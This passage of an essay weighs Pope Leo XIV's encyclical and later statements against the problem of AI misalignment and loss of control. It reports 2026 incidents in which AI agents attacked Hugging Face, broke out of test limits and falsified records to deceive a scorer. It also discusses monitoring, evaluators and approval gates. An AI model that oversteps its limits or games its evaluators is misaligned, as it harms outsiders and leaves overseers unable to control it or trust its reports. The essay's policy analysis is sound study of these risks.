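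Catastrophe would also require much worse conduct than these reports describe, and it is unknown whether the agents would have been willing to go that far. METR did not investigate whether they would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. The behavior it did observe was mixed. One agent proposed emailing a real researcher to ask for access to data, but dropped the idea after another objected that this would be manipulation. Another declined to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. But at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained records that agents had falsified in small trials of a technique meant to deceive the scorer. METR found little sign that the agents wanted to deceive people, though it said it might have missed subtler attempts.

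To learn more, investigators would have to trace the conduct to its causes. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to determine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's remedies would reliably remove the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

OpenAI plans to reward the successor to GPT-6.1 Astra for correct behaviour. If that model then describes its actions accurately in every test, it will be difficult to tell whether it has become more honest or has learned which of its statements the testers check.

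## Whether the critique's remedies would reduce the risk of losing control

A remedy for misalignment has to work even when tests can't show whether a model is honest. Leo XIV sets out most of his remedies in paragraphs 105 to 111 of *Magnifica Humanitas* and adds others on weapons in paragraphs 198 to 200. He had many harms in mind, including unfair selection and monopoly, so a remedy that does little about misalignment may still be worth having.

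### Someone who answers for each stage

In paragraph 105 Leo asks for someone to be identifiably responsible at every stage. This can help prevent harm as well as help a court assign liability afterwards, because people who expect to answer for a decision usually take more care over it. A manager at OpenAI who knew that she would personally answer for what the agents did next might have stopped the test when the alarm came in June.

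Liability also gives companies a reason to take precautions. Suppose a model has a one-in-fifty chance of doing damage of 1,000 to outsiders, and a precaution costing 10 would prevent it. A company that must pay for the damage expects to lose 20 on average, so it buys the precaution. If it wrongly believes the chance is one in 500, it expects to lose only 2 and skips the precaution. A company worth only 300 can't pay 1,000, so even if it knows the odds, it expects to lose only 6 and also skips the precaution. Misalignment makes both problems worse, because the harm is hard to foresee and could exceed any company's assets.

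Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has concluded that liability is necessary but not enough. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting regulation "in addition to existing product liability rules", and agrees that liability alone does not create the right incentives. Leo doesn't rely on liability alone either, since he asks for laws and oversight in the next paragraph.

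Naming a person responsible for a system also doesn't ensure that the person knows what the system has learned. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) makes a more demanding recommendation, that developers "thoroughly understand" the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even when they automate that work. OpenAI fell short of this because it discovered the rewards for break-ins only after the attack, so a named manager would have been responsible for rewards she didn't know about.

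The recommendation is compatible with Leo's remark that the inner workings of AI remain unknown, because a company can find out which behaviour it has been rewarding without understanding how the model works. In paragraph 111 Leo writes about the duty of developers, which a Catholic engineer could reasonably take to include finding this out.

Responsibility becomes harder to assign when AI agents do the research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations* discusses the principle that no AI should be able to improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval, but notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. If a manager has only an afternoon to read a training plan written by an agent before signing it, she is easy to identify afterwards, but her approval does little to make the resulting model predictable.

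### What slowing down would buy

Leo asks for a slower pace in paragraph 106 of the encyclical. Two months after it appeared, on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies made a related request in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. One of them was Chris Olah, who had spoken when Leo presented the encyclical, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

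The signatories want the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (quoted in Willison). Their reason is that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece 2026). They did not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Leo therefore asks for more than they did in July, since he wants a slower pace and they wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary.

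Amodei moved closer to Leo's position in September, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He argues this because AI is increasingly helping to build its successors, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have been far more dangerous with greater abilities. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

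Amodei also thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then could not act coherently or deceive anyone very well, so researchers could have learned little about such behaviour in the extra time. He now thinks that an extra year or two, if companies spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the other work he has in mind, including better operations, longer testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

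The argument about 2023 is convenient for a company that spent the intervening years building stronger models, but some evidence supports it. METR learned things from the transcripts of the July attack that nobody could have learned from a chatbot that only answered questions. Leo's case for slowness doesn't depend on whether today's models are good research subjects, because parliaments and public debate also need time. Amodei agrees that more time for public deliberation is "surely a good thing".

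Slowing down may not give researchers enough time. Suppose they need eighteen months to develop a way of telling an honest model from one that behaves well only during testing, and a model able to do great damage is twelve months away. Halving the pace of development would put that model twenty-four months away, and the method would be ready six months before it. But halving the pace would not be enough if the method took five years, and it would help little if the companies spent the extra year on new products. The remedy Amodei describes therefore requires both slowing down and doing the research.

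A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival. In the earlier example of two competing companies, each earned 20 more by skipping its safety tests, whatever the other did. A fine of 25 for skipping would make testing the better choice for both, so Leo's request for legal frameworks may matter more than his request to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position in similar terms.

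But a fine works only on companies within reach of the law. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called it a "Cold War playbook". The two governments have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but doesn't slow AI development.

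Leo and Amodei disagree most about geopolitical rivalry. Amodei would restrict China's access to advanced chips so that a slowdown does not let it overtake the United States. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Leo objects to the pursuit of geopolitical dominance itself when he asks people to "disarm" AI in paragraph 110, which Levin reads as support for international safety work. A government that renounced dominance would probably find it easier to negotiate a treaty, but it would still need to verify that the other side was complying, which Amodei rightly counts among the main difficulties.

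*AISN 65* reports that more than 50,000 people signed a Future of Life Institute letter calling for a much stricter measure than either of them, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. Such a ban would address the risk of losing control of a superintelligence more directly than slowing development would, but it would not stop a weaker agent from altering its tests.

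### Oversight and what it can measure

The independent oversight that Leo asks for in paragraph 106 would help against misalignment if the overseers can detect it. Suppose an agent breaks out of its limits in one session out of 10,000, and an inspector runs 1,000 trial sessions before the agent goes on sale. She has roughly a one in ten chance of seeing a breakout. She would need about 30,000 sessions to raise that chance to 95 per cent. These figures also assume that the agent behaves the same way under inspection, and the record of 2026 gives little reason to assume that.

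She would do better to look at how the company trained the agent. If she can see which attempts received a reward, she may find that training favoured break-ins without waiting for one to happen. This is a good argument for embedded evaluators, the first step in Amodei's plan. These outside experts would have the same continuing access as employees and would assess the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed to this in September, and OpenAI said it would do the same.

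According to Mowshowitz, the companies have let evaluators in but, to protect their intellectual property, have not given them the full access they promised. Leo's suspicion of private power applies here, because a company can sincerely want inspection and still withhold its most informative records when a competitor might profit from them.

Even with complete access, people would disagree about what to measure. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier of AI. If he is right, a legal limit on how fast the frontier moves would be hard to enforce. The same discussion also covers the dependence on METR for trusted evaluations. If the industry relies on one small organisation to decide which systems are safe, its mistakes spread as widely as a monopolist's would.

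The encyclical does not propose a rule that AI systems be tested for particular dangers before release, with consequences if they fail. Amodei proposed such a rule in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Companies that train a model using more than a set amount of computing power would have to let a qualified third party test it for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could block the release if the risks were unacceptable. He compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

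Before the current alarm, Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause when a model fails. Without such a rule, an overseer might find something alarming and write a report that the company is free to ignore. An encyclical could hardly specify test scores, but Leo could have asked for tests that can stop a release, much as he asks that no machine make lethal decisions.

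A test before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face or the three break-ins at Anthropic, because they happened during such tests. Preventing such incidents requires regulating what companies do with models internally. Amodei's outline for legislation in November goes further in this direction, with embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains the concern behind the speed limits, which is that the methods people use to secure and monitor AI systems matter much more if those systems build their own successors.

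Mowshowitz doubts that tests and audits will constrain developers. The major laboratories already test their models, he says, and a developer that wants to game a risk report probably can. He accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework to satisfy Californian law while treating another as the real one. He thinks the reports are good to the extent that the people involved respect the spirit of the exercise.

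Leo's moral demands on developers have some practical use here. A rule-maker can't anticipate every way of passing a test while defeating its purpose, as the billing agent's engineers discovered, and companies can game the measures they are judged by, as agents do. An engineer who thinks she owes the public the truth will report a doubtful result even when no rule requires it.

Oversight also needs to be independent of governments. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the American Congress, would include an emergency shutdown power. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz observes that enforcement would depend on one official in the Department of Commerce, while the bill would permanently prevent the states from acting on their own. Nobody else could enforce the law if that official had no interest in doing so.

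### Values on paper and values in a model

Leo says in paragraph 107 that alignment is not enough if a few people decide what the machines should value. Anthropic trains its models on a "constitution" that the company wrote itself. Amodei describes it as a set of values and principles that the model "reads and keeps in mind" during training (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Leo's question is why a company should write such a document.

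Suppose a government takes Leo's advice and convenes an assembly of nurses, farmers, programmers and pensioners, who agree that an AI agent must stop and ask before it does anything its user has not authorised. Their document would have a legitimacy that no company's document has. But if a company trains a model on it and also rewards the model for finishing difficult tasks, the model may learn to recite the rule and break it whenever asking would slow it down. GPT-6.1 Astra went past its users' limits in much this way.

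Public debate thus settles how the model ought to behave, but training determines its actual behavior. Amodei made a similar point in November, though not about public debate. He wrote that whether people lose control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they choose, or are required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

Debate might still help a little with misalignment, because developers make trade-offs that affect it, such as the one OpenAI makes between persistence and knowing when to stop. The assembly might decide it prefers an assistant that asks too often. This value judgement would reduce the commercial pressure to train for persistence.

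In paragraphs 198 to 200, Leo goes beyond debating values and asks people to instil values and boundaries in the models themselves. Alignment researchers want to do this too, but they don't yet know how to do it reliably. His request shows that paragraph 107 warns against leaving alignment to a few people and doesn't object to alignment itself. His request also depends on developers being able to put boundaries into a model. In July, agents knowingly exceeded their task, which calls that ability into question.

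### Decisions that nobody can undo

In the same paragraphs, Leo demands that people not leave lethal or irreversible decisions to machines. This is probably the most useful of his remedies against loss of control, because it works even if nobody knows what goal a system has learned. If a person must approve before a weapon fires, a misaligned weapon can still recommend the wrong target, but that person has a chance to refuse.

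Amodei instead proposes accountability rules for fully autonomous weapons, which would have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. He worries that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained human soldiers would be more likely to refuse. That worry seems to support Leo's rule better than his own, because his depends on weapons responding reliably to court orders, and that reliability is in doubt. The obvious military objection to Leo's rule is that a defence against incoming missiles may have only seconds to act, and an army that waits for a person's approval could lose people it might have saved.

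Leo is writing about war, but the rule could extend to ordinary software agents. When Anthropic's Mythos 5 published its harmful package, for example, withdrawing it would not undo what had already run. If the company had required a person to approve anything leaving the test environment, that person would probably have asked why an agent in a simulation was publishing to a real site.

If a company's agents ask one person for 2,000 approvals a day and she spends half a minute on each, the work takes more than sixteen hours, and she will soon start approving without reading. Requiring approval is manageable only if the company reserves it for a few kinds of action, such as deleting backups, moving large sums of money or sending code outside the company. Somebody must decide the list beforehand, and an agent may find a damaging action that isn't on it.

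The requirement to ask a person first also has to be enforced technically, because a model may fail to follow that instruction for the same reasons it may fail to follow any other. If the program that deletes backups will not run without a code that only a person holds, the agent's training matters less.

### Making AI accessible or keeping it locked up

Leo wants people to free AI from monopoly and make it "accessible", and in paragraphs 108 and 109 he asks for participation and shared data. Some AI safety proposals would instead keep the most capable models in the hands of a few companies, under strong security, so that criminals and careless users cannot get access to them. A bishop who campaigned for both the encyclical's remedies and Amodei's would eventually have to choose between them, or at least explain which kind of access he meant.

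The first argument for wide access is about power. If one or two companies own the systems that every hospital, school and ministry depends on, they can set prices and decide what the systems will refuse to do. Poor countries would have to accept their terms. Concentration also multiplies mistakes, as in the benefits office example. And outsiders need access to a model to check it.

Some people who want to slow AI down also want openness. In an open letter published the same day as Amodei's essay, Gold (2026) proposes that companies be required to release the weights of any model they offer to the public. Weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone with them and enough computing power can run or modify the model. Gold thinks such a law would slow AI development more than embedded evaluators would, and would be a real sacrifice for Anthropic. Presumably he means that a company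 has less reason to spend billions on a new model if its rivals can copy it on the first day.

The case for restriction starts from the fact that nobody can take back published weights. A user can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and then use it to attack a bank or get help with a biological weapon. Willison reports that Anthropic fears this kind of misuse, though the company says it has never advocated a ban on open-weights models. In June Amodei asked for strong security standards to protect the weights of advanced models from theft. Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that a law can't both let anyone publish whatever open model they like and deal with catastrophic risks.

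Most of these arguments for restriction concern misuse, but misalignment provides another. Suppose a model has learned to delete the records of its own mistakes. If the company holds the only copy, its staff notice after six months and withdraw the model the same day. If it has published the weights, many more people can examine the model, and one of them notices after two months. By then 50,000 people have copies, and no one can make them install a correction.

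Whether publishing or restricting the model is better depends on what else it can do. If it only keeps untidy accounts, publishing is better, because everyone learns of the fault four months sooner. If it can also break into other computers, having 50,000 uncorrected copies is far worse than learning of the fault four months later. The argument for restriction gets stronger as models become more capable, and a rule that suits today's small models could be reckless for later ones.

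Part of the conflict disappears if people get access to the capabilities they need rather than to everything a model can do. A clinic in a poor district needs good diagnoses at a price it can pay. It doesn't need the ability to find flaws in a bank's software, and a company could provide the diagnoses without publishing its most dangerous model. Sharing medical data, as Leo's paragraphs on shared data suggest, would help local researchers build their own smaller models. Similarly, everyone in a town drinks the water, but only a few trained people hold the key to the waterworks' chlorine store, and the council can dismiss them.

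The comparison also shows that restriction needs accountability, because Leo's objection stands if the key-holders own the waterworks and answer to nobody. Companies have a commercial reason to call a capability too dangerous to share, since secrecy also protects their lead. According to Alberto, the Chinese newspaper Global Times said that Amodei's plan would preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". The newspaper has reason to defend its own government's interests, but restricting a technology does leave power with whoever restricts it.

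Amodei accepts part of the critique. He warns that powerful AI could allow a sudden seizure of power, and says that a government's authority to block models must come with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Leo would probably add that people outside the companies and the government should help decide which capabilities to withhold. This could reconcile his demand for participation with restricted access, although a public body might vote to release something it did not understand.

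The remaining conflict is over openness. If only the owner has a dangerous model, researchers cannot study it without the owner's permission. Embedded evaluators get supervised access, which makes up for some of that lost freedom, but Mowshowitz's complaint suggests that it is not a full substitute.

Restriction can also fail by leaving the strongest systems running inside a few laboratories, which is where the agents were when they attacked Hugging Face. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Elon Musk's view that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Gold's law might encourage this, since it exempts models that a company keeps for internal use.

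## Whether the framing displaces concern about misalignment in practice

Embedded evaluators, speed limits and restrictions on dangerous models all need political support, and a pope influences what many voters and legislators worry about. If *Magnifica Humanitas* teaches Catholics to look for greed and domination, they may pay less attention to AI systems that misbehave without being told to. This charge of crowding out is a causal claim, so a critic can't establish it just by listing what the encyclical omits. Its readers may have come away more worried about such systems, or may never have thought about them in the first place.

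Leo XIV's statements since the summer are much easier to find than evidence of what people now believe. His statements are still relevant, because if the critique left no room for concern about misalignment, Leo would have trouble combining it with warnings about losing control of machines.

### What Leo XIV has said since the break-ins

Most of what Leo said about AI in the months after the attack on Hugging Face kept to the technocratic framing. On 11 August the Vatican announced that his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2027 would concern "disarming technology" and the moral responsibility of political leaders (Mares, 2026, *Vatican announces 'disarming technology' will be theme of next World Day*). The full theme is "Disarming Technology, Serving Peace: Politics as Preventive Responsibility" (ICN, *60th World Day of Peace theme*). According to Rioja24's *El Papa aboga por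 la paz y el desarme tecnológico*, the Vatican department responsible wants to free AI from its use as an instrument of domination. Calling AI an instrument directs attention to whoever controls it.

Ten days later Leo spoke to a network of Catholic legislators about the "subtle form of domination when algorithms decide who is seen" (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*). He asked for strong laws and independent oversight so that no single ideology or interest would dictate the values in AI systems. His listeners could write safety rules, and OpenAI had admitted only a month earlier that its agents had attacked an outside company. But Gioino reports no mention of systems that ignore the values their makers tried to give them. Of all Leo's statements since the encyclical, this one best supports the charge that his framing crowds out concern about misalignment.

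Christopher Hale, who writes Letters from Leo, a newsletter about the Pope, told Gioino that the speech repeated ideas from the encyclical. "No one reads a 200-page encyclical," he said, so a pope brings out different parts of it over weeks and months. If Hale is right, what ordinary Catholics learn from the encyclical depends heavily on which parts Leo selects.

Leo XIV (2026) named familiar dangers in *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences (24 September 2026)*, warning that people can use AI for surveillance, manipulation and discrimination. He added that cyber capabilities and autonomous weapons may bring new dangers when people develop or deploy them "without adequate safeguards and human oversight". Because the warning includes development, it covers that summer's break-ins, which happened during testing, whether or not he had them in mind.

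He then explained the danger much as Guardini had. He said that every technology reflects some understanding of the human person, and that people who gain more power to transform the world need a greater capacity to discern what serves human dignity. Later in the speech he said, about climate change rather than AI, that it is wrong to respond only after disaster has struck. That would also be good advice about an AI system that nobody can recall.

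The next day he spoke at UNESCO in Paris. Caracol Radio's *León XIV pidió en la Unesco que la tecnología no se convierta* (2026) reports that he described a paradox in which people attribute intelligence to computers but struggle to recognise the dignity of human beings, whom they judge by efficiency and discard as unproductive. Veja's *Em Paris, Papa Leão XIV alerta para os riscos da inteligência artificial* adds that he returned to the Tower of Babel, this time contrasting it with Pentecost, when people from many nations each heard the apostles in their own language. Stanciuc's *Pope Leo at UNESCO* (2026) summarises him as also saying that AI can correlate data but can't answer what life means. These points would apply equally to an AI system that never disobeyed anyone.

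### Two remarks about control

Leo came closer to the concern about misalignment on 28 August, in a speech to scholars of public administration, *Membri dell’“Institut International des Sciences Administratives (28 agosto 2026)* (Leo XIV, 2026). He said that the speed of innovation in AI forces people to ask "whether we will be able to control these machines in the future", as translated in Aleteia's *Leo XIV warns decisions “are being entrusted to machines* (2026). He also asked whether humanity might become the victim of its own inventions.

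He did not say how control might fail, and the rest of the speech turns to other kinds of control. He first objected that people are entrusting decisions about human life to machines, which is the passive kind of loss of control. Then he said that a few large economic and technological actors hold these tools and that the state struggles to control them. Within a few sentences, the problem had changed from people who can't control their machines to governments that can't control an industry. Solving the second problem would only partly solve the first, though a listener might conclude that it was enough. A government could force a company to test its models, but a company that obeyed every law could still misjudge what a model had learned.

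Leo XIV also quoted paragraph 106 of the encyclical, which defends rigorous checks and "sometimes even" a slowdown in the adoption of AI. Slower adoption, such as a hospital waiting a year to buy a diagnostic program, would not have affected the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still measuring what they could do and nobody had adopted them.

The second remark came on 28 September, on the flight home from France. A reporter asked what the United States and China in particular should do to prevent AI from posing catastrophic risks. President Trump had called fears of rogue AI a "hoax". ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026) reports that Leo said the concerns of AI experts "should be taken seriously" and that he did not consider them "fake news". He said he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night,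 but he thought it irresponsible to close one's eyes. He wanted political leaders, AI companies and social organisations to look together at what was already happening and what might come.

His answer departs from the technocratic framing in one respect, since he treated the danger as something specialists have evidence about and did not trace it to anybody's greed. When he mentioned money, he appears to have said that some people dismiss the fears as "fake news" for financial or other benefit, though his sentence was garbled and is weak evidence of his view. Critics of "criti-hype" make the opposite accusation, that companies profit by spreading such fears.

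An answer to a reporter has far less authority than an encyclical, but reach matters more than authority in judging whether the framing crowds out concern about misalignment. People who have never read *Magnifica Humanitas* may well have heard that the Pope contradicted the President about rogue AI.

### Whether the summer's incidents prompted him

About five weeks after OpenAI's admission, Leo asked whether people would be able to control these machines, and he defended the experts' fears after several AI companies had called for a slowdown. The timing may suggest that the break-ins changed his mind, but it doesn't establish that they did.

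The August speech is weak evidence for this. Leo XIV mentioned no incident in it, and the scholars had just held a conference on balance in the use of digital technology, which would have suggested the subject anyway. His fear that people may fall victim to their own inventions repeats what John Paul II wrote in 1979. His request for a slower pace also came before the industry's. Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*, points out that Leo had talked about a pause long before the September alarm.

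People around the Vatican were also discussing loss of control before OpenAI and METR explained what the agents had done. In July, Nobel laureates met at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate outside Rome. Magyar Kurír's *Párbeszéd a félelem helyett* reports that the meeting opened with *Magnifica Humanitas* and that several speakers, including the journalist Maria Ressa, then discussed the possible loss of control of AI. Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, welcomed Leo's call to disarm AI and said that only this spirit gives hope of overcoming the existential threats to humanity. The organisers must have planned the meeting well before the attack on Hugging Face.

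If the news had changed how Leo explains technological danger, the change should appear in his speeches of 24 and 25 September, when warnings from inside the industry were widespread. But his remarks on AI to the Academy could have come from the encyclical, as could the passages newspapers quoted from his UNESCO speech. When a reporter raised catastrophic risk three days later, he answered at once. The news seems to have changed the questions people asked him but not his account of where danger comes from, though he was willing to support the worried experts. However, his staff may have written the September speeches long before, in which case they are weak evidence of what he was thinking that month.

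### The meeting of 30 October

On 30 October the Pontifical Academy for Life, which advises the Vatican on bioethics, held a meeting on the future of AI with the Future of Life Institute. The guests included the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, along with Stuart Russell and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Vatican News, the Holy See's news service, described the central questions in an article that RIIAL reposted in Spanish as *IA, llamamiento a favor de las normas y la responsabilidad humana*. One of them was what guarantees people have that increasingly sophisticated AI systems will go on acting in their interest, which is the alignment problem.

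The guests at the Vatican's meeting of AI experts put the danger more strongly. 24 Chasa's *Ватиканът събра водещи световни експерти по изкуствен интелект* quotes Russell as saying that the leading developers are trying to build superhuman machines and admit that success would probably kill everyone on Earth. Tegmark warned that people could lose control of what they have created. The agenda also covered responsibility, jobs and the concentration of power, so the organisers put the critique's usual subjects on the same programme as the fear of misaligned machines.

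The Vatican's conference with Russell and Tegmark suggests that the framing has not displaced concern about misalignment, at least there. The Vatican would be unlikely to organise such a meeting if its way of thinking had made misalignment look unreal. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who chairs the commission on AI that Leo created in May, told the meeting that he wanted to move from words to policies and asked, "Who should do what?" But a day's conversation among specialists shows little about parishes or Catholic universities, and it isn't clear how much the Vatican would have done without the encyclical.

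Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*, told the participants that they seemed to share a certain unease, and offered five considerations. None is about superintelligence or extinction, though these are the main concern of some of his listeners. But the first makes a new point, that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one "whose consequences cannot be adequately foreseen or controlled", in the English wording quoted by Silverman (2026) in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*.

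Leo XIV's earlier tests mostly concern people (what they want, who profits and whether efficiency alone decides), but this one concerns the system. The coin agent described earlier and the system that the well-meaning laboratory built for the benefits office both fail it, though neither team was greedy. Leo XIV cites a numbered paragraph of the encyclical for most of his points but not for this sentence, which suggests that he wanted to go a little further than the May text.

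The sentence also covers more than misalignment. A bank's trading program might do exactly what the bank wants and still set off a panic nobody foresaw. Leo would prefer a more modest program in that case too. He compares the value of two systems and leaves others to explain why consequences escape prediction.

His second consideration could have the opposite effect on listeners. "Machines are tools, not persons," he said, and he quoted paragraph 99, on what machines do not experience. He did not quote paragraph 98, where he had written that people cultivate AI more than they build it. Someone who hears only that AI is a tool may assume it does nothing until a person uses it.

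Leo used the point more narrowly, to object to giving AI systems legal rights, because victims seeking someone to hold responsible would then confront "a faceless entity". Letters from Leo's *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons* connects this with Megan Garcia, a Florida mother whom Leo has met. Her 14-year-old son died in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot. The newsletter argues that if a company could present its model as an actor with its own rights, it could answer her without naming anyone responsible.

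The company presumably did not want the boy to die. So the argument applies to unintended harm, and a Catholic who accepts it has good reason to ask what the chatbot's makers knew about its behaviour. But the newsletter discusses who must answer for the chatbot, not how it came to behave as it did. If the framing does crowd out concern about misalignment, it may be because people who are fully aware of the harm are interested in only one of the questions it raises.

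In his third consideration, Leo said that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must remain under effective human control, and that AI must therefore be "disarmed". He urged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. When he presented the encyclical in May, he had also applied the word to the pursuit of commercial and geopolitical dominance, and John-Clark Levin had read it as support for work on the safety of general AI. That reading is harder to draw from the October speech, where Leo uses the word alongside his call for a weapons ban. Silverman likewise puts the Geneva talks in her headline and first sentence, though she quotes the line about reliable systems soon after.

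Other coverage emphasized different parts of the pope's remarks. The Associated Press focused on his final consideration, that the "most urgent" need is for international institutions able to put known principles into practice, as Mint's *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* shows. According to Letters from Leo, the passage people shared was the one about tools and persons, which had more than 1.7 million views on X by the following Monday. Without a view count for the post about reliable systems, it is unclear which of the two readers preferred.

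Marcus called Leo "by far the clearest thinker on AI among prominent world leaders", and Tegmark said that the Vatican could help steer the technology onto a better path. The researchers present did not complain that Leo had missed the point. Guests tend to be polite, but Tegmark has campaigned for years to make people fear losing control of AI, so he would have had good reason to notice if the Pope were making that harder.

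### An experiment on the opposite effect

The only substantial experiments close to this question test the opposite complaint, that talk of catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi call this the distraction hypothesis in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, then reported how worried they were about different dangers.

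Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This weakens the argument of people who praised Leo for keeping superintelligence out of the encyclical because it would draw attention away from jobs and monopolies.

The finding also gives some reason to doubt crowding out, because it suggests that people don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide among dangers. If people still worry about present harms after reading a warning about catastrophe, they might also still worry about misalignment after reading an encyclical about present harms.

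But we can't assume the reverse, that reading about immediate harms leaves concern about catastrophe intact. Participants were already very concerned about immediate harms, and news and experience sustain that concern, so a few headlines are unlikely to reduce it. Their concern about catastrophe was weaker, and weaker concerns may be easier to reduce. Some participants read about immediate effects, so a closer test would compare their concern about catastrophe with that of the other groups.

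A headline about extinction does not imply that biased software is imaginary, but a Catholic who hears the papal teaching that AI only imitates intelligence may wrongly conclude that AI can't do anything its makers did not want. The teaching would then make the danger seem less credible as well as draw attention away from it, and the experiments did not test for a loss of credibility.

The framing could also displace action on misalignment without reducing worry about it. Suppose a parliamentary committee can hold ten hearings on AI, and its Catholic chairman, inspired by Leo, devotes eight of them to jobs, monopolies and children. That leaves two for everything else, including rogue agents, even if every member is as frightened of them as before. A survey of how worried people are would not detect this.

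### What would show crowding out

No published survey seems to have asked Catholics about misaligned AI before and after the encyclical. A single survey taken now would not help much, because news reports about rogue agents have probably alarmed everybody. Suppose that in April 20 per cent of students at Catholic universities and 20 per cent at similar secular ones had called misaligned AI a serious danger, and that by November the figures were 35 and 45. The smaller rise at the Catholic universities would support the charge that the framing displaces concern about misalignment, since without the encyclical the Catholic students might have moved as far as the others. If the November figures were reversed, the critique would have drawn more attention to misalignment. Nobody can collect the April figures now, so the comparison is possible only if somebody asked at the time.

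Politics would also confuse the result in the United States, because Trump calls the fear of rogue AI a hoax and Pope Leo says it isn't. Catholics who admire Trump may dismiss the danger for reasons unrelated to the technocratic paradigm, while those who dislike him may take it more seriously because the Pope contradicted him.

Nobody seems to have cited the papal critique as a reason for dismissing a documented case of unintended behaviour. The nearest example is a column in The Contrarian that praised Leo for not wasting time on alignment, but it was about the encyclical rather than any incident, and the columnist seems to have welcomed Leo's support for an opinion already held. Nguyen and colleagues distrust the word "misaligned" when companies use it about the attack on Hugging Face, but their argument is about corporate accountability and does not depend on the papal critique. Catholics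 who share their distrust could have acquired it from the same secular debate. Some Catholics close to the Vatican, including its adviser Paolo Benanti, have kept the critique while taking superintelligence seriously.

There is no good evidence that the framing has displaced concern about misalignment, and little that would reveal it if it had. Leo's message for 1 January will be relevant because it will be a major statement on technology prepared after the break-ins. "Preventive responsibility" could mean preventing wars between states that misuse AI, but it could also mean preventing harm that no government or company wants. If Leo plainly says it includes the second, even Catholics who don't follow AI news will hear about misalignment from the Pope.

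Researchers could test this better by randomly assigning Catholic volunteers to read paragraphs 9 and 99 of the encyclical, paragraph 98, Leo's answer on the plane, or an unrelated text. Everyone would then read the same short description of the attack on Hugging Face and say how serious it was and whether anybody had intended it. If those who had read paragraphs 9 and 99 took the attack less seriously than those who had read the unrelated text, that would be crowding out, though only the effect of reading a page or two on one afternoon. If those who had read paragraph 98 took it more seriously, the effect of the critique in a parish would depend largely on which paragraph the priest quoted.
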